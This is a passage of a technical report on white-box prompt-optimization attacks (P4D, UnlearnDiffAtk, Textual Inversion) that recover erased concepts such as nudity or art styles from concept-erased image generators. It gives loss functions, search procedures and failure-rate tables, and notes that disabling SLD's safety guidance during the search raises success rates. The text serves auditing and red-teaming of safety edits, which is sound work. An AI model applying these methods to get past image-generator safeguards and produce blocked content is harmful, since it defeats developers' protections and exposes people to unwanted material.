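# White-box prompt optimization against concept-erased image generators

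## How concepts are erased from image generators and why prompts are used to test them

Concept erasure is a family of methods for editing a trained text-to-image generator so that it stops drawing one chosen thing, such as a painter's style, a kind of object or nudity. The edit often takes minutes. The main alternative, filtering the training images and retraining the generator, is expensive and only partly effective. Stable Diffusion 2.0, an open model, was trained on filtered images for 150,000 GPU-hours. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) reports that it still produced 417 pictures with exposed body parts, compared with 796 from the older version 1.4, on the 4,703 prompts of I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts, a public set of prompts that tend to produce unsafe images).

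White-box prompt optimization tests whether the erasure worked. A tester who has the edited model's weights uses gradients computed through the model to search for a prompt that brings the concept back. Papers call the edited model "sanitized", "unlearned" or "safety-driven". In this report, *erased model* covers all of these, and *original model* means the generator before the edit.

### How a latent diffusion model draws a picture

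Most erasure research works on Stable Diffusion, whose design comes from *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021). An encoder $\mathcal{E}$ compresses an image $x$ into a smaller array of numbers, the latent $z = \mathcal{E}(x)$, and a decoder turns latents back into images. The rest of the process runs on latents because they require far less computation than full-size pixels.

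Each training step takes a captioned image, draws a random timestep $t$ between 1 and $T$, and mixes the latent with noise:

$$z_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\, z + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;\epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is an array of random numbers from a standard normal distribution, with the same shape as $z$, and $\alpha_t$ is a fixed number that falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as $t$ grows. At small $t$ the picture is slightly grainy, and at $t = T$ it is practically pure noise. A text encoder, which stays fixed, turns the caption into a sequence of vectors $c$, one for each token (a word or a piece of a word). The denoiser, a network with weights $\theta$, takes in the noisy latent, the text vectors and the timestep, and puts out an estimate of the noise, $\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t)$. Training adjusts $\theta$ to lower this loss:

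$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{z,\,c,\,\epsilon,\,t}\left[\;\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) \rVert_2^2\;\right]$$

The double bars with two small 2s denote the sum of the squared differences across all entries. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over training images with their captions, noise draws and timesteps, so the loss is the average squared difference between the true noise and the predicted noise. The loss is also a rough measure of how well a text fits a picture, since the denoiser's error tends to be smaller when $c$ describes what is in the latent.

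Text reaches the denoiser through its cross-attention layers, which *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) describes. Each layer multiplies the text vectors by two learned matrices, $W_k$ and $W_v$, to get a "key" and a "value" for every token. Each region of the half-finished image has a "query", and the better the query matches a token's key, the more of that token's value flows into that region. Several erasure methods edit only $W_k$ and $W_v$ in the denoiser.

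To make a new picture, a sampler starts from pure noise $z_T$ and removes it in steps. At each step it runs the denoiser twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt $\varnothing$, and exaggerates the difference:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing, t) + s\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing, t)\big]$$

This is classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022) introduced in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. The guidance scale $s$ is usually well above 1, so the picture follows the prompt more closely than the bare prediction would make it. (The denoiser can handle an empty prompt because training drops the caption at random some of the time.) The sampler then uses $\tilde\epsilon$ to estimate the clean latent and adds back a little less noise than before. In the common deterministic version, DDIM, the step is

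$$\hat z = \frac{z_t - \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;\tilde\epsilon}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}, \qquad z_{t-1} = \sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}}\;\hat z + \sqrt{1-\alpha_{t-1}}\;\tilde\epsilon$$

After dozens of denoising steps, the decoder turns the last latent into an image. Generating an image therefore takes many passes through the denoiser, while computing one sample of the training loss takes only one. This difference in computation matters a good deal when calculating gradients.

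### What each erasure method changes

Write $\theta$ for the original model's weights and $\theta'$ for the erased model's. The method in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, known as ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion), fine-tunes the denoiser so that its prediction for the concept's prompt moves to the wrong side of the unprompted one:

$$\epsilon_{\theta'}(z_t, c, t) \leftarrow \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing, t) - \eta\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing, t)\big]$$

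with $\eta$ setting the strength. After this, the words "Van Gogh" push the picture away from Van Gogh. The variant ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, and its designers recommend it for styles that a user would ask for by name. ESD-u trains the remaining layers of the denoiser, for things like nudity or objects that can turn up in a picture without any mention in the prompt.

*Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues, 2023) introduces Concept Ablation, which retrains the model to treat the target prompt like a broader "anchor" prompt, so that a request for olive trees in the style of Van Gogh yields an ordinary painting of olive trees. The retraining can change the cross-attention matrices, the text embedding or the whole denoiser. Forget-Me-Not (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) fine-tunes the denoiser for about 35 steps to reduce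 the attention from image regions to the concept's tokens. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) replaces training with a least-squares problem. Its solution gives new $W_k$ and $W_v$ that map an artist's name to the keys and values of the word "art" while preserving the keys and values of a list of protected concepts.

Two other methods leave the weights unchanged and alter only the sampling. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022) introduces a method of the same name (SLD), which makes an extra noise prediction at every step, conditioned on a description of the unwanted content, and uses it to steer the image away from that content. The simpler method, a negative prompt, replaces $\varnothing$ in the guidance formula with the name of the unwanted concept. Anyone who runs the model on their own machine can skip either step, which was the main argument for editing the weights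 instead.

Papers classify these methods inconsistently. *Prompting4Debugging* (Chin, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) calls SLD and negative prompts "guidance-based" and classifies ESD separately as fine-tuning, whereas *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) classifies ESD as guidance-based. Looking up which weights changed is safer than relying on these labels.

### Why a pass on ordinary prompts says little

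Researchers usually test erasure by prompting the model with the concept's name, generating a few hundred images and counting how often the concept appears. Early methods did very well on this test. "Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models", the 2023 paper that introduced ESD, says that the method removes a concept permanently and that even a user with access to the weights could not circumvent it.

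Kumari and colleagues had already noticed that when they changed only the text embedding, a small spelling mistake in the prompt could bring back the ablated concept. The model could still draw the concept, and the change had blocked only one way of prompting for it. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) point out that a diffusion model returns a coherent picture even for a nonsense prompt such as "asdf hjasfk", so a coherent picture without a dog in it is poor evidence that an erased model can no longer draw dogs.

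Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023) tested seven erasure methods in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*. They kept each erased model's weights fixed, learned one new word vector from a few example pictures (a technique called Textual Inversion), and used the new "word" in a prompt. They generated 500 images for each of ten everyday objects and measured the share that an image classifier recognized. For the erasure method ESD, the average was 0.2% with ordinary prompts and 60.1% with the learned vectors, compared with 77.9% for the original model with ordinary prompts. For UCE, another method, the average rose from 2.9% to 59.4%. For the parachute, ESD's rate rose from 0.0% to 94.2%, close to the original model's 96.2%. Pham and colleagues concluded that the methods probably act as a kind of input filter, blocking the concept's name and phrases near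 it but leaving the concept in the model, where other inputs can still reach it.

The learned vector might have carried the concept in with it, since the search that produced it used pictures of parachutes. Pham and colleagues checked this by training two small generators on handwritten digits, one of which never saw a particular digit. Textual Inversion worked significantly worse for that digit on the generator that had not seen it. The search also sometimes failed on objects. On models edited with Forget-Me-Not, it recovered no churches, though it recovered French horns in 59.0% of images, so a learned vector evidently cannot make a model generate arbitrary concepts. However, the digit control was small, and a vector free to take any value is still a more permissive test than a prompt somebody could type.

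Lu and colleagues later ran both kinds of search on the same erased models. The figures below show the percentage of images in which a classifier detected the concept, averaged over ten objects and three art styles. UnlearnDiffAtk searches for tokens that can be typed. Gradient ascent, in the last row, is a blunt erasure method that trains the weights to increase the denoising loss on the concept.

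| Erasure method | Ordinary prompts | UnlearnDiffAtk | Textual Inversion | Unrelated concepts, ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 26.8 | 71.2 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 21.0 | 65.9 | 71.3 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 16.6 | 31.8 | 70.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 6.5 | 0.6 | 52.2 |

On ordinary prompts, all four methods appear to have erased the concept, so that column doesn't show how much UCE and gradient ascent differ. Lu and colleagues interpret the difference as one between *avoidance*, where the model avoids drawing a concept it still could, and *removal*, where the model is unlikely to produce pictures of the concept whatever the input. The last column shows that gradient ascent also damaged much that nobody had wanted to erase.

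A fixed list of prompts can mislead even without an adversary. In *Beyond Prompt Attacks*, Zhu (2026) found nudity in 14.1% of SLD's images on I2P's sexual-content prompts, which are mostly worded indirectly. On explicit prompts the rate was 85.5%, close to the original model's 88.2%. Published results for the same method can also differ widely. On plain prompts for a church, Pham and colleagues found churches in 10.0% of UCE's images and Zhu in 85.9%, though both used Stable Diffusion 1.4 as the base model. The gap probably comes from how each ran the edit and counted the results, but it is a good reason to audit the model at hand instead of relying on a published figure for its method.

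### Searching for the worst prompt

A tester can't try every prompt, because even one object has endless synonyms, misspellings and indirect descriptions. The tester can sample more of them or search for the prompt most likely to make the model generate the erased concept. One successful prompt is enough to refute a claim that the concept is gone. If a determined search finds none, even under conditions that favor the tester, that is stronger evidence of erasure than the failure of another thousand ordinary prompts.

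Fine-tuning an erased model on pictures of garbage trucks will usually make it draw garbage trucks, but this is little evidence that it could draw them before. The search therefore changes only the input, and Pham and colleagues forbade their attacker to modify the weights. White-box access is still a realistic assumption for models whose developers publish the weights, and ESD was meant to stop users who have those weights.

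The diffusion loss makes the search practical. In training, the prompt is fixed and gradients adjust $\theta$. A tester can instead freeze the weights at $\theta'$ and use the gradients to adjust the text input $c$ until the erased model denoises a picture of the concept well. Textual Inversion does this with a free vector. Finding real words is harder, because each gradient step moves the vector slightly, usually to a point that doesn't correspond to any word.

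Two groups published such searches for real words within weeks of each other in the autumn of 2023. Chin and colleagues built on automatic prompt tuning for language models, where methods such as AutoPrompt and PEZ use gradients to pick a prompt's tokens. Their tool, Prompting4Debugging (P4D), searches for a prompt that makes the erased model's noise predictions match the original model's. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *To Generate or Not?*, built on research into adversarial examples, which are small calculated changes to an image that make a classifier mislabel it, and adopted that field's practice of judging a model by its worst case. Their UnlearnDiffAtk uses the erased model as its own classifier and needs no second generator. They describe P4D as concurrent work that they learned of while preparing their own paper. A third search, RECORD, followed in 2025. The early tools remain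 in use; for example, *HOSE* (2026), which proposes a new erasure method, uses P4D as its white-box test.

A failed prompt search is evidence only about prompts, and only about one way of searching for them. Zhu objects that prompt search tests whether some string retrieves the concept, not how likely the model is to produce it, and that the result depends on the attack. Results from Lu and colleagues support this. RECE, a strengthened relative of UCE, produced the concept in only 7.2% of images under UnlearnDiffAtk, but in 36.5% when the original model ran the first 5 of 50 denoising steps and the RECE model ran the rest. Those first steps may have put some of the concept into the latent, which would make it easier to recover.

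The tester first chooses an objective, a quantity that the search minimizes as a proxy for bringing the concept back. The tester then decides whether to search over hard prompts, made of real tokens that a user could type, or soft prompts, sequences of free vectors that need not match any words. Both choices affect how many GPU-hours the audit takes and how much access it needs, including whether it requires the original model. After the search, the erased model generates images from the prompts found, and a classifier or a person decides which images contain the concept. The success rate is hard to interpret without the rate for the same prompts before the search altered them. The standard method is not enough for some models. Developers have trained some erased models against these attacks, and newer generators such as Flux predict a velocity from noise towards an image instead of the noise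 itself, so the loss given above does not apply to them as written.

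## Matching the original model's predictions: Prompting4Debugging

Prompting4Debugging (P4D) uses the original model's noise predictions as a guide. Because the original model can still generate the erased concept, a tester can use these predictions to see what the erased model would have to predict to generate it too. Chin and colleagues intended P4D as a debugging tool for developers, who normally have access to both models.

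### From a target image to a loss

Suppose a developer has erased French horns. The tester takes a prompt $P$, such as "a photo of a French horn", runs it through the original model, and keeps the resulting picture $x$ as the target image. The encoder turns $x$ into a latent, and the tester adds noise for some timestep $t$ to get $z_t$. Both denoisers then receive this same noisy latent. The original model also gets $P$, while the erased model gets a candidate prompt $P^*$. The loss is the squared distance between their two predictions:

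$$\mathcal{L}(P^*) = \left\lVert\, \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_P, t) - \epsilon_{\theta'}(z_t, c_{P^*}, t) \,\right\rVert_2^2$$

Here $c_P$ and $c_{P^*}$ are the text vectors for the two prompts. Both sets of weights stay frozen, and the gradient changes only $P^*$. The target is the original model's noise prediction, not the true noise $\epsilon$ used in the training loss.

For a model edited with ESD, one can work out roughly where this loss starts. ESD pushes the prediction for the concept's prompt to the wrong side of the unprompted one, with strength $\eta$. If that training worked perfectly, putting $P$ itself into the erased model gives

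$$\mathcal{L}(P) = (1+\eta)^2 \left\lVert\, \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_P, t) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing, t) \,\right\rVert_2^2$$

An empty prompt, whose prediction ESD should leave unchanged, gives the same expression without the factor $(1+\eta)^2$. At $\eta = 1$, the original prompt therefore has four times the loss of an empty prompt, and the search has to find words whose effect ESD did not reverse.

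### Why matching predictions should give matching pictures

With a deterministic sampler such as DDIM, each latent depends only on the previous latent and the predicted noise. Two models that start from the same noise and make the same prediction at every step will therefore produce the same image. In practice their predictions match only roughly, and it is less obvious how similar the final images will be.

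Hsu, Tsai and colleagues (2023), in *Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?*, derive the loss for samplers that add a little fresh noise at each step. Such a sampler draws $z_{t-1}$ from a normal distribution with a fixed spread $\sigma_t$. The mean of that distribution is a linear function of $z_t$ and the predicted noise. If $b_t$ is the size of the coefficient on the predicted noise, the two models' means lie $b_t$ times as far apart as their predictions. The derivation measures the gap between the models with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. For two normal distributions with the same spread, it equals the squared distance between the means divided by $2\sigma_t^2$. Adding up the steps gives the divergence between the two models' distributions over entire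 denoising paths:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{z_t}\!\left[ \frac{b_t^2}{2\sigma_t^2} \left\lVert\, \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_P, t) - \epsilon_{\theta'}(z_t, c_{P^*}, t) \,\right\rVert_2^2 \right]$$

The average is over the noisy latents that the original model produces while generating images for $P$. A prompt that brought the sum to zero would make the erased model generate French horns exactly as often as the original does. P4D's loss is one term of this sum, for a single timestep and without its weight, so a search that keeps changing the timestep lowers a reweighted version of the sum.

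Kumari and colleagues had already used the same reduction to erase concepts. Their method, Concept Ablation, trains the model's weights on fixed prompts, whereas P4D changes the prompt and leaves the weights alone.

The derivation leaves some gaps. P4D computes its loss on noisy versions of one finished picture, but generation starts from pure noise and may pass through latents where the two models were never compared. The loss for a fine-tuned model also compares predictions without guidance. At a scale of 7.5, guidance multiplies any remaining error in the prompted prediction by 7.5 before it enters the picture. Hsu and colleagues add that, in practice, the two models need similar architectures, because otherwise their noise predictions aren't comparable and the squared difference means little.

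There is some evidence that the matching works anyway. Chin and colleagues used CLIP, a model that turns images into vectors whose directions reflect their content, to compare the target images with those ESD generated from P4D's prompts. The average cosine similarity (1 means the same direction) was 0.73 for one variant of P4D and 0.74 for the other, compared with 0.40 for random tokens. However, shuffling the words of $P$ gave 0.66, and P4D also chooses its final prompt by image similarity, so the remaining gap can't be attributed entirely to the loss.

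### The two variants and the search loop

P4D keeps an adjustable vector for each token it can change. Before computing the loss, it replaces each vector with the nearest vocabulary entry so that the optimization ends with a hard prompt.

The P4D-N variant discards the wording of $P$ and starts from 16 random vocabulary tokens. P4D-K keeps $P$ and inserts new tokens into it, and the search may change only those. According to Chin and colleagues' conference slides, one learnable token goes before $P$ and another after every three of its tokens, so an eight-token prompt gets three new ones. The result is easier to read than a P4D-N prompt, and a longer $P$ gets more tokens that the search can change.

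Either way, the search makes 3,000 gradient updates with a batch size of 1. Because the loss from a single timestep is a noisy guide to the finished image, P4D chooses the final prompt by comparing images. Every 50 updates, it runs the erased model on the current prompt and measures how similar the resulting image is to the target. Of the 60 prompts tested this way, it returns the one with the most similar image, which need not have the lowest loss.

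The search has no minimum similarity, so it always returns a candidate, even when it has failed. The score also covers the whole picture, so a candidate can score higher for its background as well as for the horn. An auditor who cares only about the horn might do better to rank the candidates with a horn classifier.

### Failure rates on prompts that the defences had blocked

Chin and colleagues first filtered each set of prompts, keeping those that produced the unwanted content on the original model but not on the protected one, judging from three images per prompt. Of 854 I2P prompts associated with nudity, 361 passed this test for ESD. Because of this filtering, the success rate without an attack is zero by construction.

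They then ran P4D on every remaining prompt and generated three images from each result. An attack counted as successful if a classifier found the concept in at least one of the three. They call the share of successful prompts the failure rate, meaning the defence's failure. The comparison methods did no search and used 16 random tokens (Random-N), random tokens inserted into $P$ (Random-K), or the words of $P$ in a shuffled order.

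The results date from 2023 and 2024. The negative-prompt model ran on Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the others on version 1.4. SLD-MAX and SLD-STRONG are two strength settings of Safe Latent Diffusion. All figures except those in the first row are percentages of prompts.

| | Nudity, ESD | Nudity, SLD-MAX | Nudity, SLD-STRONG | Nudity, negative prompt | Car, ESD | French horn, ESD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
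| Number of test prompts | 361 | 204 | 112 | 209 | 91 | 200 |
| Random-N | 0.95 | 8.21 | 10.55 | 2.64 | 4.68 | 0.50 |
| Random-K | 14.13 | 22.94 | 23.12 | 18.24 | 22.71 | 18.85 |
| Shuffled words | 11.36 | 27.74 | 21.96 | 11.44 | 22.47 | 14.65 |
| P4D-N | 50.65 | 25.67 | 34.03 | 25.44 | 40.42 | 62.62 |
| P4D-K | 47.19 | 38.69 | 37.84 | 20.36 | 34.87 | 29.50 |
| Either P4D variant | 66.58 | 52.66 | 55.29 | 40.98 | 56.64 | 72.74 |

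The search clearly had an effect on ESD, since 16 optimized tokens brought back nudity for about half of the prompts and 16 random tokens did so for fewer than 1%. Earlier figures still circulate. In the first version of the paper, from September 2023, Chin and colleagues reported 54.29% for P4D-N and 49.58% for P4D-K on the same test. The difference from the later figures matches the share of detections that human checkers later rejected as false alarms.

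The results in some of the other columns are weaker. On SLD-MAX, P4D-N did slightly worse than shuffling the words. Random-K reached 22.71% on cars, so only about 12 percentage points of P4D-K's result can be credited to the optimization. Random insertion probably does so well because of how the test prompts were chosen. A prompt that produced no car in three images might produce one in the fourth, and any small change to the wording amounts to another try. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) studies this effect without any attack, and describes prompts that look safe in a first test but bring the erased concept back from different starting noise. An audit that filters its prompts should therefore also rerun the unchanged prompts with fresh noise, and subtract their success rate before crediting the search.

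The 62.62% figure for French horns comes from 200 test cases that all use the same prompt. The original set had ten identical prompts, and Chin and colleagues extended it by running that prompt with more random seeds, the numbers that fix the starting noise. The cases therefore vary in starting noise and target image, but not in what the prompt requests. The car set had only 91 prompts, and the gap between P4D-N and P4D-K on it is about five prompts.

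The large gap between the two variants on French horns (62.62% and 29.50%) may come from the wording that P4D-K has to keep. If $P$ names the horn, the name stays in the prompt and keeps triggering the edit, while P4D-N can drop it. On ESD, the two variants were almost equal for I2P's nudity prompts, which are mostly worded indirectly. This explanation is only a guess from the results, but it suggests using P4D-N when the test prompts name the erased object.

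The last row of the table counts a success by either variant, so it gives each test prompt two searches and six images. The ESD column implies that both variants succeeded on about 31% of the prompts, P4D-N alone on 19% and P4D-K alone on 16%. Chin and colleagues also tried prompts of 8, 16 and 32 tokens on ESD, and the first version of the paper reports success rates of 54.85%, 54.02% and 59.00%. No length was clearly best, but at least one length worked for 78.67% of the prompts. Setting the length equal to that of $P$ produced fewer working prompts than the fixed 16 tokens on three of the four protected models. They recommend running several lengths and pooling the results. That is sensible for finding faults, but a pooled rate tends to rise with the number of searches, so two pooled rates are comparable only if they come from the same number of searches.

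The columns are also hard to compare because each protected model was tested on its own set of prompts. SLD-STRONG's 55.29% is based on 112 prompts that it had blocked, and ESD's 66.58% on 361. A weak defence lets many prompts through before the attack, and the filtering excludes those prompts from its score. ESD has the highest failure rate for nudity in the table, but Chin and colleagues consider it the most effective of the four before the attack. Ranking defences requires one common set of prompts, including those that get through without an attack.

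### Switching the filter off during the search

Chin and colleagues call the safety text in SLD and negative prompts a text filter, although it doesn't reject any prompts. They left it on throughout the main experiment. The search combined the candidate prompt with the safety text and applied the safety guidance to the predicted noise before computing the loss.

They then repeated the search with the filter off, but turned it back on to generate the test images. The prompts still had to get past the full defence, so the success rates in the two conditions are comparable. The figures are again percentages of the nudity prompts.

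| | P4D-N, filter on during search | P4D-N, filter off | P4D-K, filter on during search | P4D-K, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLD-MAX | 25.67 | 40.98 | 38.69 | 39.11 |
| SLD-STRONG | 34.03 | 50.25 | 37.84 | 42.79 |
| Negative prompt | 25.44 | 27.93 | 20.36 | 32.46 |

Every figure rose, though one by less than half a point. Chin and colleagues call this "information obfuscation" and suggest that the filter narrows the range of text the search can explore. They compare it to obfuscated gradients, a known problem in image classifier research, where a defence spoils the gradients an attack follows, so the classifier looks robust but is still vulnerable to other kinds of attack.

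SLD does not change Stable Diffusion's weights, so with the filter off, the two denoisers in the loss are the same network, and $P$ itself would give a loss of zero. The search then has the easy task of finding different tokens that make an ordinary Stable Diffusion model predict what it predicts for $P$. Many of the resulting prompts evidently get past the filter when it is turned back on. If the filter stays on during the search, every gradient also passes through the safety guidance, which pushes the prediction away from the content the search is meant to produce.

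This explanation also fits the tiny gain for P4D-K on SLD-MAX, because a prompt that already contains all of $P$ has little left to match once the filter is off. The explanation fits less well with the negative-prompt row, where P4D-K gained 12 points and P4D-N only 2.5.

The ablation shows that an audit can find a low failure rate because its search was hampered. Under P4D-N, SLD-MAX looked about twice as robust as ESD when the filter was on during the search, but most of that advantage disappeared when the filter was off. The code that Chin and colleagues released has a setting for this, so testing both ways takes only extra computing time. This works only for defences with a removable part, which ESD lacks because its edit is in the weights.

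### New seeds, other models and a simple defence

P4D searches with the seed listed for each prompt in the I2P data set. The resulting prompts might work only with that starting noise, so Chin and colleagues tested every successful prompt with ten new seeds. On ESD, an average of 7.4 of the ten seeds produced an unsafe image for P4D-N's prompts and 7.3 for P4D-K's. On the negative-prompt model the averages were 7.7 and 7.4, and on the two SLD models they were all above 9. The prompts evidently did not depend on a single seed, although the standard deviation on ESD was nearly 3, so some worked much less reliably than others.

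The seed test included only prompts that had already succeeded, so it is useful for judging the three-image rule. A prompt that shows the concept in 74% of its images has a 98% chance of showing it at least once in three, while a prompt that shows it in only 10% still has a 27% chance. The failure rate counts either prompt as a full success if any of the three images shows the concept. The seed test indicates that most of P4D's successes were of the stronger kind, but it did not cover prompts that failed on three images and might have worked on a fourth.

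The prompts also transferred to other protected models, though mostly in one direction. Of the P4D-N prompts found on ESD, 94.90% worked on SLD-MAX and 62.24% on the negative-prompt model, but only 17.78% of those found on SLD-MAX worked on ESD. Perhaps the ESD prompts transferred better because they had to get around edited weights, whereas SLD-MAX still has the original ones. The original model produced nudity for only 81.12% of the ESD prompts, so about a fifth worked on the erased model but not on the original. A developer who collects attack prompts by testing them on the original model would miss these.

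Chin and colleagues also tested whether the prompts P4D found could be used for defence. For each test prompt, they added the earlier attack prompt to the model's negative prompt and ran P4D again. With the filter on during the search, P4D-N's failure rate fell from 25.44% to 19.62% and P4D-K's from 20.36% to 10.05%. With the filter off, the rates fell from 27.93% to 25.36% and from 32.46% to 23.44%. The improvement looks larger with the filter on, but the filter also hampers the search. An auditor who saw only P4D-K's 10.05% would overestimate the defence, because the rate is more than twice as high with the filter off.

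This defence also used information that a deployed system would lack, namely which earlier attack belonged to which test prompt. A second search still found new prompts. Chin and colleagues present the defence as a preliminary experiment and suggest adversarial training, in which a developer trains the model on the attacks that the search finds, as a more serious version.

### What later papers mean by a P4D result

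Later papers use the name P4D for several different tests. The most informative tests run a new search against each defence. Gong, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this in *DSS*, using Stable Diffusion 1.4, to compare other defences with their own. They report percentages of images and use CLIP similarity to judge whether a picture is in the style of Van Gogh. MACE is a newer erasure method that trains small add-on weights.

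| Van Gogh's style | Ordinary prompts | P4D prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Ablation | 10.0 | 45.0 |
| ESD | 11.5 | 24.5 |
| MACE | 8.0 | 32.0 |
| SLD | 22.0 | 31.5 |

On ordinary prompts ESD did slightly worse than Concept Ablation and MACE, but under P4D it did best of the four. For nudity the order was different, with 66.5% for ESD, 52.5% for SLD and 30.5% for MACE, so a P4D result for one concept doesn't reliably predict the result for another. The close match between ESD's 66.5% and the 66.58% that Chin and colleagues found for it is a coincidence, because one figure counts images and the other counts prompts for which at least one of two searches succeeded.

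A new search can still be too weak to recover an erased concept. *Rethinking the Vulnerability of Concept Erasure and a New Method* (2025), which introduced RECORD, ran P4D with 64 tokens and a random start, generating 50 prompts and ten images per prompt. Against AdvUnlearn, an erasure method that trains on attack prompts, P4D's success rate stayed in single digits for most concepts. RECORD reached at least 33% for every concept with the same number of tokens, so the model could still draw concepts that P4D rarely recovered.

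Other papers run no search. *VideoEraser* (2025), which proposes a defence for video generators, uses a list of 151 P4D-N prompts and 121 P4D-K prompts that Chin and colleagues released as an extension of I2P. The list contains only prompts that succeeded against all four of their protected models, so ESD or SLD would perform very poorly on it by construction. For any other defence, it is a fixed set of old attacks that were not optimized against that defence. A low score shows that the defence blocks those 272 prompts, but a new P4D search might still get through.

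## Using the erased model as its own classifier: UnlearnDiffAtk

Unlike P4D, UnlearnDiffAtk needs only the erased model and a target image for its search. Its loss is the erased model's error in predicting the noise that the tester added to that image. Zhang and colleagues derive this loss by treating the erased model as an image classifier whose labels are prompts. Other groups showed earlier in 2023 that diffusion models can classify images this way.

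### How a denoiser can classify an image

A text-to-image model starts from a prompt and produces an image, while a classifier starts from an image $x$ and picks a label. Bayes' rule connects the two. If the candidate labels are the prompts $c_1, \dots, c_n$, then

$$p(c_i \mid x) = \frac{p(c_i)\, p(x \mid c_i)}{\sum_j p(c_j)\, p(x \mid c_j)}$$

If every prompt is equally likely in advance, the priors $p(c_i)$ cancel, and the predicted label is the prompt under which the model is most likely to produce $x$.

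A diffusion model does not give $p(x \mid c)$ directly. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023), in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, replace its logarithm with the evidence lower bound, a quantity that never exceeds the log-likelihood and that diffusion training pushes up. The exact bound gives each timestep's error its own weight. Li and colleagues set all the weights to 1, as in ordinary training, because other weightings made the classifier less accurate. Apart from a constant, this leaves the average denoising error with a minus sign in front:

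$$\ell(c) = \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) \rVert_2^2\,\right], \qquad p(c_i \mid x) \approx \frac{\exp(-\ell(c_i))}{\sum_j \exp(-\ell(c_j))}$$

To classify an image, one encodes it, adds random noise at a random timestep, runs the denoiser once with each prompt and records the squared errors. After many repetitions, the prompt with the lowest average error becomes the label.

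An auditor who compares candidate prompts by their denoising error should use the same noise for all of them. Li and colleagues found that the error varies so much between noise draws that even thousands of independent draws could not reliably separate the labels. The difference between two prompts' errors is much steadier when both are computed on the same noisy latent. Their example is a photo of a Great Pyrenees, a large white dog, with "Samoyed", another white breed, as the competing label.

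With no extra training, Stable Diffusion 2.0 correctly identified the breed in 87.3% of pet photos and the class, out of 1,000, in 61.4% of ImageNet photos. On ImageNet, the smallest CLIP model tested scored 58.2% and a much larger relative of CLIP scored 76.8%. On aircraft models, the diffusion classifier scored only 26.4%. When Li and colleagues used a single timestep, accuracy on pets was highest at about $t = 500$ out of 1,000, but spreading the timesteps evenly worked better than concentrating them there. Later work, surveyed in *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026), has proposed other timestep weightings and noise chosen for classification, and has found that accuracy depends on the kind of image as well as on the timesteps.

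The probability formula is an approximation. *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2023) proves that it holds if the gap between the log-likelihood and the negative (weighted) denoising error goes to zero for every label. An equal gap for every label would also be harmless, because it would cancel. In an erased model, however, the gaps may not be equal, because developers have deliberately changed the model's predictions for some prompts. The probabilities therefore deserve little trust, but a tester who only wants a working prompt can check whether it works by looking at the generated images.

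### An example with three labels

Suppose the target image is a photo of a garbage truck and the possible labels are "garbage truck", "school bus" and "church". The errors below are made up. Real errors are sums over thousands of latent entries, so they would usually give probabilities much closer to 0 or 1.

| Label | Original model: error | Original model: probability | Erased model: error | Erased model: probability |
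|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garbage truck | 1.2 | 61.3% | 2.9 | 22.4% |
| School bus | 1.9 | 30.4% | 1.9 | 61.0% |
| Church | 3.2 | 8.3% | 3.2 | 16.6% |

For the original model, $\exp(-1.2) = 0.301$, $\exp(-1.9) = 0.150$ and $\exp(-3.2) = 0.041$. They add up to about 0.492, and 0.301 is 61.3% of that. The erased model has a much larger error for "garbage truck" and labels the same photo a school bus. (The example assumes that the edit left the other two errors alone.)

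If the tester replaces the label "garbage truck" with a string of odd tokens for which the erased model's error is 1.4, that string gets a probability of 56.4%, the highest of any candidate. UnlearnDiffAtk searches for such strings.

For a model edited with ESD, one can work out why the concept's own name stops winning. Take one noisy latent of the truck photo, and let $a$ be the true noise minus the original model's unprompted prediction. Let $b$ be the change that the prompt "garbage truck" makes to that prediction. The original model's squared error is $\lVert a \rVert^2$ without a prompt and $\lVert a - b \rVert^2$ with one. ESD trains the model to make the opposite change, $-\eta b$, so if the training worked perfectly, the erased model's error with the prompt is $\lVert a + \eta b \rVert^2$. Whenever the prompt helped the original model, meaning that $\lVert a - b \rVert^2 < \lVert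 a \rVert^2$, a little algebra gives

$$\lVert a + \eta b \rVert^2 \;>\; \lVert a \rVert^2 + \eta(1+\eta)\lVert b \rVert^2$$

The erased model therefore denoises an image of a garbage truck worse with the prompt "garbage truck" than with an empty prompt. A search could find a better prompt if other tokens still move the prediction roughly in the direction of $b$.

### From the classifier to a loss

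Let $P^*$ be the candidate prompt, $x_{\text{tgt}}$ the target image, and $\ell$ the erased model's denoising error on that image. Zhang and colleagues start by asking for the prompt that the erased model considers the most probable label:

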